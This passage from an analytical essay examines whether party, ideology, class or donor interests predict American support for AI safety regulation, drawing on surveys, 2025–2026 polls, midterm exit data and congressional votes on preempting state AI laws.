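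A third survey did find a political difference on regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI that can feel and perceive the world from its own point of view. Among the public, more right-wing people were less supportive of regulating such systems, and more religious people were more supportive. The AI researchers' politics did not predict their views in the same way. These analyses were exploratory, so some of the results may be due to chance.

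These results have limited relevance to frontier safety laws. Someone might want to regulate AI that can feel to protect people from it, to protect it from people, or because creating it seems wrong. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these reasons. The results are most relevant for people whose main concern is human safety, and 59 percent of the public thought AI that can feel would be more dangerous to humanity than AI that can't. But a conservative could reject legal protection for machines and still want companies to test whether their models can help make biological weapons.

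The three studies can all be right. The one that found a clear political difference asked only Americans, and asked them about regulation. Palm and colleagues asked Americans about AI but not about regulation, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation but combined answers from seven countries. American conservatives may worry about AI as much as other people do but like government remedies less. That would resemble the "solution aversion" that psychologists found on climate change, although in that case the aversion also changed what people believed about the problem.

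### Polls by party

American polls also show that the gap between the parties depends on the question.

| Poll | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | Not separate | 50% |
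| Survey researchers writing for Talking Points Memo, August 2026 | Oppose a data centre in their community | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| Sacred Heart University, after the November 2026 election | Concerned about misleading AI-made political content | 69% | Not reported | Over 75% |

Gallup's question comes closest to the dispute over safety rules, because Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed. Support for rules was higher among Democrats, but nearly four in five Republicans also favoured them. The wording may have raised support, since few people object to data security and respondents didn't have to choose a particular law.

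The other questions are less useful for judging opposition to safety rules. In the survey covered by Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 1,000 adults were also asked to explain their views on data centres. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A Republican who would welcome a data centre may simply want the jobs or tax revenue.

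The Sacred Heart poll, reported in WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026), covered only Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. Republicans there were slightly more concerned than Democrats, but people may worry mainly about fakes that hurt their own side.

The Gallup and Pew figures date from more than a year before Trump called warnings about AI a hoax. Voters often adopt the positions of politicians they trust, so Republican opinion may have changed since. In October 2026, AP-NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A figure that high probably includes many Republicans or independents, which suggests that Trump had not persuaded most of the country.

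Voters had not firmly decided which party they trusted on AI either. On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small lead on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats, with nearly two-thirds of voters wanting the government to regulate AI. Trump's "hoax" post appeared the day before the first poll came out, too late to have influenced many of its answers, so it may have reduced support for his party between the two polls. But two polling firms with different methods can also get results this far apart when voters' opinions have not changed.

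### What voters cared about in November

Voters can dislike AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The economy was the top issue in the CBS News (2026) exit poll, followed by the state of democracy. The economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the election, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

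CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres.

In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account. This does not prove that the issue won votes for Democrats, because some people may have turned against Trump over prices and then against the data centres he was promoting.

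People's worries about AI have little effect on how they vote, which gives politicians a lot of freedom. A Republican senator could vote against a safety bill that most of his supporters like and lose very few of them, because they vote on prices and party. He may have more to fear from a donor, an activist or a president who cares intensely about AI. A bill can therefore fail along party lines even when voters in both parties want it.

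### Officials and recorded votes

Some older evidence suggests that party matters more among officials. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans in both years, but Republican support rose to a majority by 2023. Conservatism changed little in that time, so the officials were probably responding to the technology or the publicity around it. Local officials have little power over frontier developers, and both surveys predate the fights over SB 1047 and preemption.

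It is hard to tell from the votes in Congress whether party predicts opposition. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by 215 to 214. No Democrat voted for it, but the bill was mostly about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Less than six weeks later, 52 of the Senate's 53 Republicans joined every Democrat in voting to remove the moratorium.

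Neither the House vote nor the Senate vote accurately shows who opposed preemption. The House split almost perfectly by party, while the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium, joined the majority once it was clear that he had lost.

Divisions among Republicans are easier to see in state politics. The Utah committee voted for Fiefia's bill, and 98 Republican legislators signed the June 2026 letter against preemption. But the letter's 203 signers were self-selected and made up less than 3 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. Some may also have signed to protect their own power rather than because they wanted safety rules.

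No published study appears to relate votes on AI safety bills to donations or to DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists often use to place members of Congress on a left-right scale based on their recorded votes. The Senate vote of 99 to 1 would not help such a study, because senators from across that scale voted the same way.

A useful study would need a close vote on a bill that dealt only with frontier AI. If ideology mattered most, the members furthest to the right would oppose the bill whether or not they had received money from the AI industry. If party loyalty mattered most, Republicans would vote together regardless of their ideology scores, and would change sides together when Trump did. Recorded votes might still miss the decisive moment, because party leaders often don't allow a floor vote on a bill that divides their members.

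### Donors and activists

Weak effects among voters do not rule out strong ones among the people who fund campaigns and lobby legislators. If major donors and political activists made up 0.5 percent of the population, and those on the right scored three points lower on support for regulation than the others, the estimated effect of ideology in the whole population would change by about 0.015 points. The standard error of Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate for people on the right is 0.068 points, more than four times as large. Their survey would probably have missed the effect even though it included about 70 such people.

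Lundgren and Tallberg did find differences between social classes. They compared 1,632 people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, but its preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. People with money and status may be more comfortable with AI without being more hostile to the state. But most of them are not political donors, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance.

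Technology entrepreneurs, who include many of the donors in the AI fight, have unusual politics. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed them for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019) and found them liberal on redistribution and social questions but conservative on regulation, a combination rare among other wealthy Americans. The researchers concluded that this came partly from values the entrepreneurs brought to the industry, which supports the conviction explanation. But the study predates the dispute over frontier AI, and a general dislike of regulation does not show what someone thinks about testing a dangerous model.

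People who care about a subject may connect it more closely with their politics. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled survey answers about the European Union's AI rules. Most people's support for legal requirements depended mainly on whether they thought existing rules went far enough. But among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, views on regulation were more closely tied to politics. If the same is true of Americans, polls of the general public will understate how political the argument is among those who take part in it.

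A survey of donors could test whether ideology or financial interest better explains opposition, because American campaign records identify most people who give more than $200 to a federal candidate. Researchers could ask conservative donors with and without large AI investments about the same rules, such as safety reports, approval before release and a halt to AI development. If both groups opposed safety reports equally, ideology would be the better explanation, but if only the investors opposed them, financial interest would be. Progressive donors with AI investments would provide a further check, since their ideology would favor regulation while their investments would give them a reason to oppose it.

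Large election surveys could help too. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. A group making up 0.5 percent of that sample would have about 400 people, enough to detect a large difference if the survey asked about AI safety rules and political donations.

The best evidence about activists' motives would come from asking the same people more than once. If Republican volunteers who favoured safety rules in August 2026 opposed them by October, loyalty to Trump would explain the change better than free-market belief, because their economic views are unlikely to have changed in two months.
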